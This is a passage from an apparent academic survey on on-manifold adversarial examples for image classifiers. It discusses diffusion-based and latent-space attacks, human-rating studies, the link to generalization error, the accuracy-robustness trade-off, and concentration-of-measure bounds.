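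Other attacks change the image while the model is generating it. During denoising, AdvDiff adds gradients that push the image towards a wrong class. *ScoreAdv* (2025) does something similar, and carries over content from a reference image using a map of its important regions. NatADiff steers generation towards images where the true class and the wrong class meet, which is where it is hardest to be sure that the true label still applies. According to *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), Diff-PGD instead alternates between ordinary gradient steps and a pass through the diffusion model that makes the image look natural again.

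In all of these methods, the diffusion model is meant to keep the image natural. The label depends on how much of the original or reference image survives, and the techniques used to preserve its appearance do not compare the probabilities of different labels.

The reported results are good. *ScoreAdv*, for example, reports the best success rates and image quality on ImageNet and the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, against ten target models. But in *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) found much less convincing images in a large study with human raters. They attacked a network trained to resist small pixel changes, using 2,966 ImageNet photographs, and asked people to rate real and adversarial images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They treated an average difference of up to 0.2 between the real and adversarial ratings as negligible. Besides DiffAttack, they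 tested ACA, which moves along a low-dimensional manifold in a diffusion model's latent space, and AdvPP, which samples images that are both likely to fool the classifier and close in meaning to the original.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, adversarial images | Mean rating, real images | Difference | Adversarial images close to real ones in feature space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.4 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 99.7% |
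| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 95.8% |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.2 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 98.6% |

People could easily tell the adversarial images from real photographs. ACA, the method that most explicitly follows a manifold, often produced entirely new images that only vaguely resembled the original. The attacks targeted a robust network, which probably made these results worse, since fooling it takes larger changes than fooling an ordinary one. The raters judged whether somebody had modified a picture, not what it showed, so the study is evidence about realism but not about how often the true label changed.

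The last column of the table gives the share of adversarial images that fall in the neighbourhood of real ones, as measured in the internal features of a separate vision network. By this test nearly all the images are close to the data, including the many that people recognized as modified, so automatic checks can mislead. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 measures of the difference between an adversarial image and its original, and found that none reliably predicted the human ratings.

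The word "manifold" can be used even more loosely. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (Liu, Guo and Gao, 2026) describes an attack that pulls its images back towards the manifold. This step can be as simple as resizing the image or reducing the number of brightness levels, though the paper also allows the use of a diffusion model and states that the simple versions are only approximations.

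### How the constructions fail

In one of the EMNIST examples from Stutz and colleagues, the attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8. If the tail covered eight pixels of full brightness, removing it would change each of them by 1, giving the perturbation an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. A pixel attack with an L∞ limit of ε = 0.3 could only dim the tail, but the latent-space attack can remove it by changing each number in the latent code by at most 0.3. Some on-manifold adversarial examples therefore fall outside the usual limits for pixel attacks.

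If the classifier no longer answers 8, this looks like a clear success, because an 8 without a tail is still an 8. But the attack compares the final image with an original that the decoder may never have reproduced correctly. The total change has two parts:

$$\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)-x=\big[\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)-\mathrm{dec}(z)\big]+\big[\mathrm{dec}(z)-x\big]$$

The first part comes from the attack, and the second is reconstruction error. Ten numbers can't capture every detail of a person's handwriting, so the tail may already be missing from dec(z). If the classifier gets dec(z) wrong, the attack succeeds with ζ = 0. The image may still reveal a classifier error, but finding it took no search, and counting it inflates the success rate. Zhao and colleagues' definition allows this because it compares the classifier's answer on the generated image with its answer on the original. They do note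 that an accurate inverter is important, and that fine-tuning its code gives better examples.

The remedy is to classify dec(z) before the attack, discard the images for which dec(z) is already misclassified, and show the final image next to both x and dec(z). The problem does not arise on FONTS when the attack uses the true decoder, because Stutz and colleagues supply the exact settings for every image.

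The decoder's output may also not be a real 8. The two loops may fail to join, or part of a stroke may fade into a grey smear. Stutz and colleagues show an irregular "A" of this kind, and say that most of their on-manifold examples for CelebA are not very realistic. Even if random samples from a decoder look realistic, attacked images may not, because an attack searches for codes that give high loss, and images unlike anything in the training set often do. A useful control is to change the codes randomly by the same amount and decode them. If these images look realistic and the attacked images do not, the search has exploited flaws in the decoder.

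Another way to check whether generated examples lie on the manifold is to compare their distance to the data with that of unmodified test images. Stutz and colleagues did this using nearest neighbours. In some cases, the distances of on-manifold adversarial examples were hard to tell from those of test images, and in others the adversarial examples were further away. They attributed the difference to how well each VAE-GAN had approximated the data.

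The limit on the code can also be misleading, because code changes of the same size can change the image by different amounts. A small change ζ moves the image by about ‖Jζ‖ in pixel space, where J is the generator's Jacobian, and this distance depends on the starting point and the direction of ζ. A step of 0.3 in one direction might slightly thicken the 8, while in another it might remove its tail.

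Squiggles are an extreme case. In one version of the dataset, the code includes the amplitudes of 300 waves in each of two coordinates, and the drawing program rescales every curve to the same size. Doubling all the amplitudes moves a typical code by about 24 units without changing any pixels, yet a change of only 0.075 in other directions lowered accuracy by about four percentage points. This kind of mismatch is easy to detect by decoding several points between z and z + ζ and measuring how much the image changes at each step. Stutz and colleagues are probably right that a norm limit on the code is more meaningful than one on pixels, but the limit's value can't be compared between models.

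The true label may also change. Suppose the search continues past the tail and opens the left side of both loops, so that the image looks like a 3. A decoder trained only on 8s can still produce this image if its training data include some very carelessly written 8s. If such images are ten times as common among 3s as among 8s, and the two digits are equally frequent, the probability that the image is an 8 is 1/11, or about 9%. A classifier that predicts 3 is then correct, so the image is not an adversarial example under Definition 1, even though its code stayed within the model for 8s.

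With separate class models, we can test for this by finding the closest image that each of the ten decoders can produce. If the decoder for 3s comes as close as the decoder for 8s, the label is in doubt. It is more reliable to ask several people what the digit is, without showing them the original. Fazlija and colleagues' definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires the label chosen by most human annotators to be the same before and after the attack.

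## Whether on-manifold vulnerability is ordinary generalization error

On-manifold adversarial examples, like ordinary test errors, are images that the data distribution could have produced but the classifier gets wrong. Stutz and colleagues therefore argue that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", so anything that lowers the test error should also make on-manifold attacks fail more often. Stutz and colleagues treat robustness to regular attacks as a separate matter.

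### Attack success as test error falls

To vary the test error without changing the network's architecture, Stutz and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on training sets of 250 to 40,000 images. At each size, they averaged the results over five copies with different random starting weights. They attacked 2,500 test images in latent space and 1,000 in pixel space. Their success rate is the share of correctly classified test images for which the attack finds an error. Images the network already gets wrong count towards the test error but not the success rate, so the two figures can't agree just because they count the same mistakes.

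As the number of training images grew, both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. The relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to their generative models, arguing that the attacked clothing images were not close enough to the networks' actual errors. This is plausible, but the generative models were also poor on CelebA, where the on-manifold success rate still fell with the test error.

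The pattern also held for other architectures and for two attacks that limit the L2 norm. It was weaker for transfer attacks, which use adversarial images made against a different network. These succeeded much less often than direct attacks, in some cases 10% of the time or less compared with at least 80%.

The success rate of regular attacks barely changed as the test error fell, except on adversarially trained networks, where the two were clearly related. Part of the reason may be that attacks with ε = 0.3 were too strong to reveal differences between networks. For fully connected networks, the regular success rate stayed near 100% at every training size. Stutz and colleagues count this as an especially clear case, but a rate already at its maximum can't show whether less accurate networks are more fragile. Two other results are harder to explain this way. The L2 attacks succeeded less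 often, and their success rates were still roughly constant. On CelebA, Stutz and colleagues also measured the average perturbation size, which has no such ceiling, and reached the same conclusion.

They describe regular robustness as "independent of generalization" in their abstract, but in their conclusion they claim only that the two are "not necessarily contradicting goals", because more training data does not make a given network less robust. The experiments support the weaker claim, because they vary test error mainly by changing the amount of training data, and the adversarially trained networks are a counterexample to independence.

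### An average and a worst case

The argument that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors relies on their having "non-zero probability" under the data distribution. A continuous distribution gives every individual image a probability of zero, including the images in the test set, so the claim is literally false for such distributions. The argument can be repaired by considering small regions instead of single images. A network's scores vary continuously with the image, so if a wrong label scores strictly higher than all the others at one point, it also does at all nearby points. If the true label is the same throughout this region and the distribution has positive density there, the region has positive probability. Every such adversarial example is then surrounded by ordinary test errors, and a network with a generalization error of exactly zero has no on-manifold adversarial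 examples.

The repaired argument does not establish the patch's probability. It could be one in a billion. A test set of 10,000 images would then almost certainly miss the patch, but an attack might still find it. Stutz and colleagues note that, with the exact decoder for FONTS, the search finds hard images regardless of how likely they are.

Let M be the set of points on the manifold that the classifier gets wrong, and let M_η be the set of points within a distance η of M. Leaving aside perturbations that change the true label, an attacker who can move a point by η along the manifold succeeds on all of M_η. If μ is the data distribution, then

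$$\mu(M_\eta)=\underbrace{\mu(M)}_{\text{generalization error}}+\underbrace{\mu(M_\eta\setminus M)}_{\text{correct, but close to an error}}$$

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack in the same way, into the natural error and what they call the boundary error, and use this to design TRADES, a training method that trades accuracy off against robustness. The boundary error can be anything from zero to nearly one for the same natural error.

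The red and blue line segments from the beginning show how much the two can differ. If the classifier gets a single stretch of the blue segment wrong, 0.05 long, an attacker who can move points by up to 0.1 succeeds on 6.25% of the data, including the 1.25% that the classifier already misclassifies. If the errors instead form ten stretches, each 0.005 long and spaced evenly 0.2 apart along the blue segment, the generalization error is still 1.25%, but every blue point is within 0.1 of an error, so the attacker succeeds on half of all the data.

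The experiments by Stutz and colleagues are therefore informative. Their attack success rate leaves out images that the network already gets wrong, so it reflects only the boundary error, and the definitions don't require the boundary error to fall with the test error. The two did fall together in the networks they trained, but more training data could lower both even if they are different quantities. The shape of the relationship also depended on the attack. It was roughly linear for the L2 version of projected gradient descent but seemed to be curved for the Carlini–Wagner attack. The two quantities can't be identical, because the test error does not depend on any attack.

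A more demanding test would compare networks that reach the same test error in different ways, such as one trained on more data and one with a better architecture. If on-manifold vulnerability is just generalization error, on-manifold attacks should succeed equally often against both. *Adversarial Spheres* gives an example in which the error rate is very small but most points are close to an error.

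### Errors near the true boundary

Kindermans and Staats's network had a test error of 1.25% on Squiggles and an error of 5.2%, about four times as high, under the most effective latent-space attack. A better attack could only increase this ratio. On-manifold vulnerability clearly exceeded test error, but it was small, and very different from the case of the ten scattered pieces.

Pixel attacks were far more damaging. With an L2 limit of 0.15, accuracy fell from 98.75% to 12.86%. A perturbation of this size is very hard to see. Spread evenly over the 3,600 pixels of an image, it would change each pixel by only 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 1.

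Kindermans and Staats also tested the network on a new distribution of legitimate curves, drawn by the same program but from a different mathematical family. Accuracy barely fell, to 98.72%, although an almost invisible change to the pixels had reduced it by 86 percentage points.

Repeating the experiment with images of 120 × 120 pixels provides a rough check on the pattern that Stutz and colleagues found. The test error fell to 0.41%, and the error under the most effective latent-space attack fell to 1.38%, about 3.4 times the test error. But the network became more vulnerable to pixel attacks. The on-manifold error again followed the test error, while the pixel-space error did not, although this compares only two networks, and the resolution changed rather than the amount of data.

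Kindermans and Staats also asked whether the network's mistakes were on hard images. They measured difficulty by how far a curve's latent code has to move to change the true label, which happens when a crossing appears or disappears. They estimated this distance as the smallest perturbation limit at which a latent-space attack changed the recomputed label. The attack used gradients from a different network, trained on the other family of curves, so that the tested network's own weaknesses would be less likely to distort the measurement. This estimate is an upper bound on the true distance, since a better search might find a smaller change that also works.

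About 53% of misclassified test images were within 0.01875 of the true boundary, the smallest distance tested, compared with 6% of all test images. Since the test error was 1.25%, the network therefore misclassified about 11% of the images within that distance and 0.6% of the rest. Many of the self-intersecting curves it misclassified have crossings that are also hard for a person to spot.

On average, errors under the latent-space attack were closer to the true boundary than typical images but further from it than test errors. This would be expected if the attack mostly finds images near ordinary errors, which lie close to the boundary. The distances of pixel-attack errors from the boundary were distributed much like those of all images, so a curve with one large, obvious loop was about as easy to attack as an ambiguous one.

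This is better evidence for the link between on-manifold vulnerability and generalization than the correlation alone, because it shows that the two kinds of error tend to occur in the same places. However, nearly half of the test errors were outside the narrow band around the boundary, and Kindermans and Staats acknowledge that some mistakes remained relatively far from it. Squiggles is also an unusually favourable case, with clean labels and about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet. The same network reached 89.35% accuracy with about 33,000 training images and 97.95% with about two million. Most image classifiers learn harder tasks from less data, so their errors may be less confined to hard images.

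### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Stutz and colleagues argued against the view that a classifier has to give up accuracy to become robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that on some data it does. Suppose each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 90% of the time, and 1,000 weak features, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 times the label. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but the sign of their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can shift the weak features' means from 0.1 to −0.1 times the label, so that their average gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is immune to this attack, but its accuracy is 90%. *From Approximation to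 Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, still explains the trade-off with a construction of this kind, in which a robust classifier has to ignore the weak features.

Stutz and colleagues object that such an attacker has changed the true label. Whether they are right depends on how we define the true label. If it is the most probable label under the data distribution, they are right. But if it is the label a person would give, and people can't perceive the weak features, then the true label stays the same and the classifier has made an error. In that case, the construction describes a real conflict between accuracy and robustness, provided that real images contain such features.

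Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked instead whether the classes in real image collections are close enough together to force a trade-off. They measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distance was 0.737 on MNIST, where the typical attack limit is 0.1, and 0.212 on CIFAR-10, where it is 0.031. On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, it was 0.094 for a limit of 0.031, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. Each distance is more than twice the attack limit, even on MNIST with the larger limit of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used.

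Such a gap is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose that any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier's answer doesn't change. This argument also works for data on a thin manifold, because it requires only the gap between classes. It does not apply to the data of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the classes overlap.

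The proof is correct, but the measurements cover only the images in the collections. Adding images can reduce the smallest distance between classes but never increase it, and some handwritten 1s and 7s are indistinguishable. On Squiggles, the classes touch, since a curve can come arbitrarily close to crossing itself. Yang and colleagues reply that even if the true distributions come close together, such images are too rare to appear in the test sets. This is a good answer for benchmarks, because a loss of several percentage points can't come from images that the test set doesn't contain. But it leaves open how to find the classifier, because nobody knows the full set of possible images in each class.

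Some experiments also support a trade-off. Dong Su and others compared 18 existing ImageNet classifiers and reported that the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, lists this among several studies that found a significant trade-off. Stutz and colleagues object that the 18 classifiers differ in architecture and training, while their own experiments keep the model fixed. The two results are compatible, because more accurate architectures may be easier to fool even if giving any one of them more data does not make it easier to fool. The comparison by Su and others is more relevant to choosing between existing models, but it does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable.

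Another explanation is that robust classifiers have to be more complex. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) reports that Preetum Nakkiran found a problem on which no linear classifier can be both accurate and robust, and attributed this to the classifiers' simplicity. Results from Yang and colleagues on MNIST fit this explanation. With the strongest setting of TRADES, their smaller network's accuracy fell from 99.20% to 97.54%, while their larger network's rose slightly, from 99.51% to 99.59%. The larger network also correctly classified 98.73% of images under attack. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) includes a theorem that adversarial training lowers accuracy by a fixed amount even with unlimited data, except in one special case.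 But the theorem covers only a restricted family of models, so it does not rule out a more flexible model that avoids the loss.

Morris and colleagues study the opposite extreme, where the classifier can divide the space into two classes in any way. They compare the boundary that is best under attack with the Bayes boundary, which gives the lowest possible error without an attack. The distance between the two is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. An earlier bound by two of them was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is the number of input coordinates. With ε = 0.1 and d = 784, that factor is 0.997, which made the old bound practically useless for images, while the new factors are 0.1 and 0.32.

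This is a strong result against an inherent conflict for very flexible classifiers, but it has little bearing on images that lie on a thin manifold. It assumes that the data have positive density throughout the space, which leaves no off-manifold region where the boundary could be misplaced. The finite-data version also requires a number of samples that grows at least as fast as ε^(−1.5d). For the same ε and d, that is 10¹¹⁷⁶ before any constants, far more than anyone could collect.

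Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that finite data is the main cause of the tradeoff. They point out that people are accurate and are not fooled by imperceptible changes, so a classifier can be both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, they found that the accuracy lost through adversarial training shrank as the training set grew, which suggests the loss might disappear with unlimited data. Stutz and colleagues found that adversarial training on FONTS could match the accuracy of normal training with 1.5 to 2 times as many images.

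Training on extra, correctly labelled images can reduce accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues explain why with linear regression, where the model predicts a number by multiplying each input coordinate by a weight and adding the results. In a numerical version of their example, the true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training point is (0, 0, 1). Many sets of weights fit this point, and the method selects the smallest, (0, 0, 1). Adding the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct value, 1, changes the smallest weights that fit the data to (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the second weight, which was correct, is now wrong by 0.5.

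How much this matters depends on how much the data vary in each direction. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variances of 1 for the first and 9 for the second, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5. The extra point was correct, and the model still got worse. In general, the change is

$$L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{std}})-L_{\text{std}}(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}})=v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

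The left side is the error without the extra data minus the error with it, so a negative value means the extra data increased the error. Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, v is the part of the true weights that the model learns from the extra data, and w is the part it still hasn't learned. Here v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w = (0.5, −0.5, 0), so the first term is 2.5, the second is −4, and the total is −1.5. The first term is never negative, and the second can outweigh it only if the data vary more in some directions than others. The second term is zero once the training points span the whole space, because w is then zero.

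Data near a manifold vary a lot in tangent directions and hardly at all in normal ones, so this kind of harm could plausibly affect them. Fitting perturbations that are mostly normal to the manifold can introduce errors along it, where they can substantially increase generalization error. Stutz and colleagues offer a similar but less formal explanation, suggesting that an adversarially trained network has to learn seemingly random noise patterns that leave the manifold as well as the task.

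The experiments by Yang and colleagues also point to a failure to generalize. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of training images under attack, but only 44% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, narrowed such gaps between training and test accuracy. On SVHN, it raised the accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54% to 62%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-10, where TRADES with dropout reached 86.43% accuracy, compared with 93.87% for normal training. Overfitting explains part of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, but most of it remained with dropout.

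Raghunathan and colleagues tried to reduce the loss with robust self-training. They trained a normal network, used it to label unlabelled images, and then adversarially trained a second network on these images together with the original ones. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with small pixel changes, and separately with rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's size. Both self-trained networks in the table used 500,000 unlabelled images.

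| Perturbation | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | Normal | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | Robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Rotations and shifts | Normal | 94.6% | 0.2% |
| Rotations and shifts | Worst of 10 random changes | 95.0% | 73.9% |
| Rotations and shifts | Robust self-training | 95.8% | 75.1% |

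For pixel changes, self-training recovered more than half of the accuracy lost through adversarial training. This slightly overstates the benefit, because normal training also improved, to 96.4%, when given the same unlabelled images. Adversarial training with self-training was still 4.6 percentage points below that. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes lower accuracy on unperturbed images as a frequent drawback of adversarial training, so later methods have evidently not eliminated it.

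Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised robust accuracy from almost nothing to 73.9%, and standard accuracy also rose slightly. On FONTS, rotations and shifts stay on the manifold by construction. This is only roughly true for photographs, since few CIFAR-10 images show a car tilted by 30 degrees, but a tilted car is still far more like a real photograph than a car with adversarial noise is. In these experiments, accuracy and robustness therefore conflicted for perturbations that mostly leave the manifold, but not for rotations and shifts, which stay close to it.

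## How a small error rate can leave errors close to most inputs

On the two line segments, an attacker could reach either 6.25% or half of the data at the same error rate, depending on how the errors were arranged. On a high-dimensional sphere, the arrangement matters much less, because even the most favourable one leaves nearly every point close to an error. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

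### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses data from two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and half over a sphere of radius 1.3, and each point is labelled by the sphere it lies on. The data manifold has an intrinsic dimension of 499 and a codimension of 1, whereas image data are thought to have a low intrinsic dimension and a high codimension.

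They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, then tested it on 20 million new ones and saw no errors. To search for errors on the manifold, they ran projected gradient descent and rescaled the point to its original length after every step. This returns the point to its own sphere, so its true label can't change and the search doesn't require a generative model. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the nearest errors they found were 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors.

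A simpler network helps explain how rare errors can be close to most inputs. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network makes no errors if all 500 coefficients αᵢ are between 0.59 (1/1.3²) and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was only about 10⁻²⁰. A random point has roughly 1/500 of its squared length in each direction, so the sum depends on the average coefficient, and the errors in individual coefficients cancel out. An attacker can cause a misclassification by moving the point so that more of its squared length is in the directions with the worst coefficients. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the network on 50 million points instead, all 500 coefficients were within the range.

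### The bound on distance

Let M be the set of errors on the inner sphere, μ(M) the share of the sphere it covers, and d(M) the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. For any classifier, in D dimensions,

$$d(M)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(M))}{\sqrt{D}}$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.999) = 3.09 means that a normal variable is more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean 0.1% of the time. The theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, but Gilmer and colleagues checked the formula against the distances of a million random points and found it was close without any extra factor.

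The proof relies on a known result that, among all sets covering a given share of the sphere, a cap is the furthest from a random point on average. A cap is the part of the sphere above a certain height. The squared coordinates of a point on the unit sphere add up to 1, so each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of 1/√D, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions, and is approximately normally distributed. A cap that covers 0.1% of the sphere therefore starts at a height of 3.09 × 0.045, or about 0.14. Since most points are within a few hundredths of the equator, they need to move only about 0.14 to reach the cap. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, a cap covering the same share starts at a height of 0.998, almost at the pole, and most points are far from it.

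The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling the distance from 0.14 to 0.28 would require reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in three billion. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks with three architectures and different amounts of data, and the measured distances were close to the bound whenever they could estimate the error rate. On this dataset, the only way to increase the distance substantially is to reduce the error rate. This result is the strongest support for the view that on-manifold robustness is generalization, although the two are far from proportional.

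The bound applies only to classifiers with a nonzero error rate, so it does not make errors inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gets close to zero error with a modest amount of data. Two random points are almost always about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, about 1.64 if they are on different spheres, and about 1.84 if both are on the outer sphere. Linking all pairs of points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41 therefore connects the inner points to each other and leaves the outer points isolated.

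The bound probably does not apply to images. It depends on the dimension of the sphere the data fill, not the number of pixels. In 20 dimensions, an error rate of 0.1% would allow an average distance of roughly 0.7 times the radius, which is not a small perturbation. Images are also spread very unevenly, and Gilmer and colleagues used this to show that no similar bound can explain the vulnerability of MNIST classifiers. They took the direction in which MNIST images vary most and placed a flat boundary across it, with 1% of the images on the far side. If that 1% were a classifier's errors, the average distance to an error would be 6.59. A standard convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had a higher error rate, 1.4%, but an average distance of about 5.0. The true distances may be smaller, since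 attacks can miss the nearest error. But it is hard to explain by error rate alone why the network with twice as many errors had nearly four times the distance.

### Other distributions

The argument for the sphere needs only the property that nearly all of the data lie close to any set containing at least half of them. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, measure this with a function α(b), the largest share of the data that can be more than b away from such a set. If the error rate is above α(b), an attacker who can move inputs by b can reach an error from more than half of the data. To see why, call a point safe if no error lies within b of it, and suppose at least half of the data were safe. Then at most a share α(b) of the data could be more than b from every safe point. Since the error rate is higher than that, some error would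 lie within b of a safe point, which contradicts the definition of safe. An attacker who can move inputs a further distance c can reach an error from all but at most a share α(c) of the data.

This covers spheres, Gaussian distributions and the unit cube. It also covers any data with independent coordinates, if distance is the number of coordinates changed. For example, with 784 independent pixels and an error rate of 1%, changing 65 pixels is enough to reach an error from at least half of the images. Real pixels are far from independent, since neighbouring ones are usually similar. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether image data are concentrated in this sense, and the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes several later attempts to estimate concentration from datasets.

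Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, make an assumption about density instead. Suppose that images fill a cube with pixel values from 0 to 1, and let U be the highest density of a class, where a uniform distribution has density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to this class, then the share of the class that is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of a different answer is at least

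$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the bound is 99.97%, even though a distance of 1 is small compared with the cube's diagonal, which is 55 for CIFAR-10-sized images. But if a class used only half of each pixel's range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the bound would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. The attacks by Shamir and colleagues on CIFAR-10 needed perturbations of only 0.3 on average.

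If the data lie exactly on a low-dimensional manifold, the density is infinite and the theorem gives no bound. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can thicken the manifold by adding random noise to every pixel, then apply the theorem to the noisy images. This makes U finite but not small, since noise of up to 0.25 in either direction still allows a density as high as 2³⁰⁷². The theorem may therefore apply without giving any information about small perturbations.

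They also prove that having more pixels does not in itself make images easier to attack. If each MNIST pixel becomes a block of b × b identical pixels, the L2 perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the L2 norm of the image. In their experiments, CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers for enlarged MNIST digits with almost the same number of pixels. They attribute at least part of the difference to CIFAR-10 images being more spread out, and concede that nobody can know the exact limits for real images.

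### Data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, work with an assumption that suits data on a manifold. Images come from a generator whose codes follow a standard normal distribution in k dimensions. The generator is smooth in the sense that moving the code by some distance moves the image by at most L times as much. If the classifier assigns no class to more than half of the images, the share of images on which its answer changes within a distance η along the manifold is at least

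$$1-\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}$$

At η = 2L, this is 83%. Codes typically have a norm of about √k, so if k is large and L is not, a distance of 2L is small compared with the norm of a typical image.

This theorem counts every change in the classifier's answer, including changes at the true boundary between classes, where a perfect classifier should change its answer. Shafahi and colleagues also compare the answer with the original label, even if the true label has changed. So neither theorem proves that adversarial examples exist in the sense used here, which requires the true label to stay the same. The results of Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues count only real errors, but they require an error rate above zero.

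Fawzi and colleagues also compare robustness on the manifold with robustness to arbitrary changes. Any classifier can be modified, without changing its answers on the manifold, so that its robustness to arbitrary changes is at least half its robustness on the manifold. The modified classifier finds the generated image closest to its input and returns the original classifier's label for that image. If an attacker moves a generated image by r, the closest generated image is at most r from the result, and therefore at most 2r from the starting image. The answer can change only if the original classifier gives a different label to some generated image within 2r of the starting image.

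They tested these limits using a GAN with 100 latent dimensions. The table gives the size of the perturbation that changed the classification of a quarter of the images, as a fraction of a typical image's length.

| Dataset and network | Test error | Theoretical upper bound | On-manifold changes | Any pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 0.36 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.36 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
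| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.10 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet, adversarially trained | 16.0% | 0.10 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The normally trained CIFAR-10 network changes its answer after on-manifold perturbations 17 times smaller than the bound, and after arbitrary pixel perturbations 500 times smaller. Its on-manifold robustness is thus about 30 times its robustness to arbitrary perturbations, although the theorem shows that a factor of 2 is achievable. Adversarial training reduces the factor to about 4. The unavoidable limit on robustness within the manifold therefore explains very little of the weakness to arbitrary perturbations, which comes mostly from the particular classifier.

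We don't know whether real images come from a smooth generator, but we can still bound the average distance using an approximate generator by adding the approximation error to the bound. Fawzi and colleagues also argue that if only large changes can fool people, then natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the geometric argument to convolutional networks with random weights.

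### Data that permit a robust classifier

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, take human vision as evidence that robust classifiers for images exist, and ask what this implies about the data. They use "concentrated" in a different sense, for data that lie almost entirely in a region of tiny volume. They prove that if a classifier withstands L2 perturbations of size ε on all but a share δ of the data, then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its images inside a volume of at most

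$$C\,e^{-D\varepsilon}$$

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. With D = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, for images scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, this is less than a ten-trillionth of that region.

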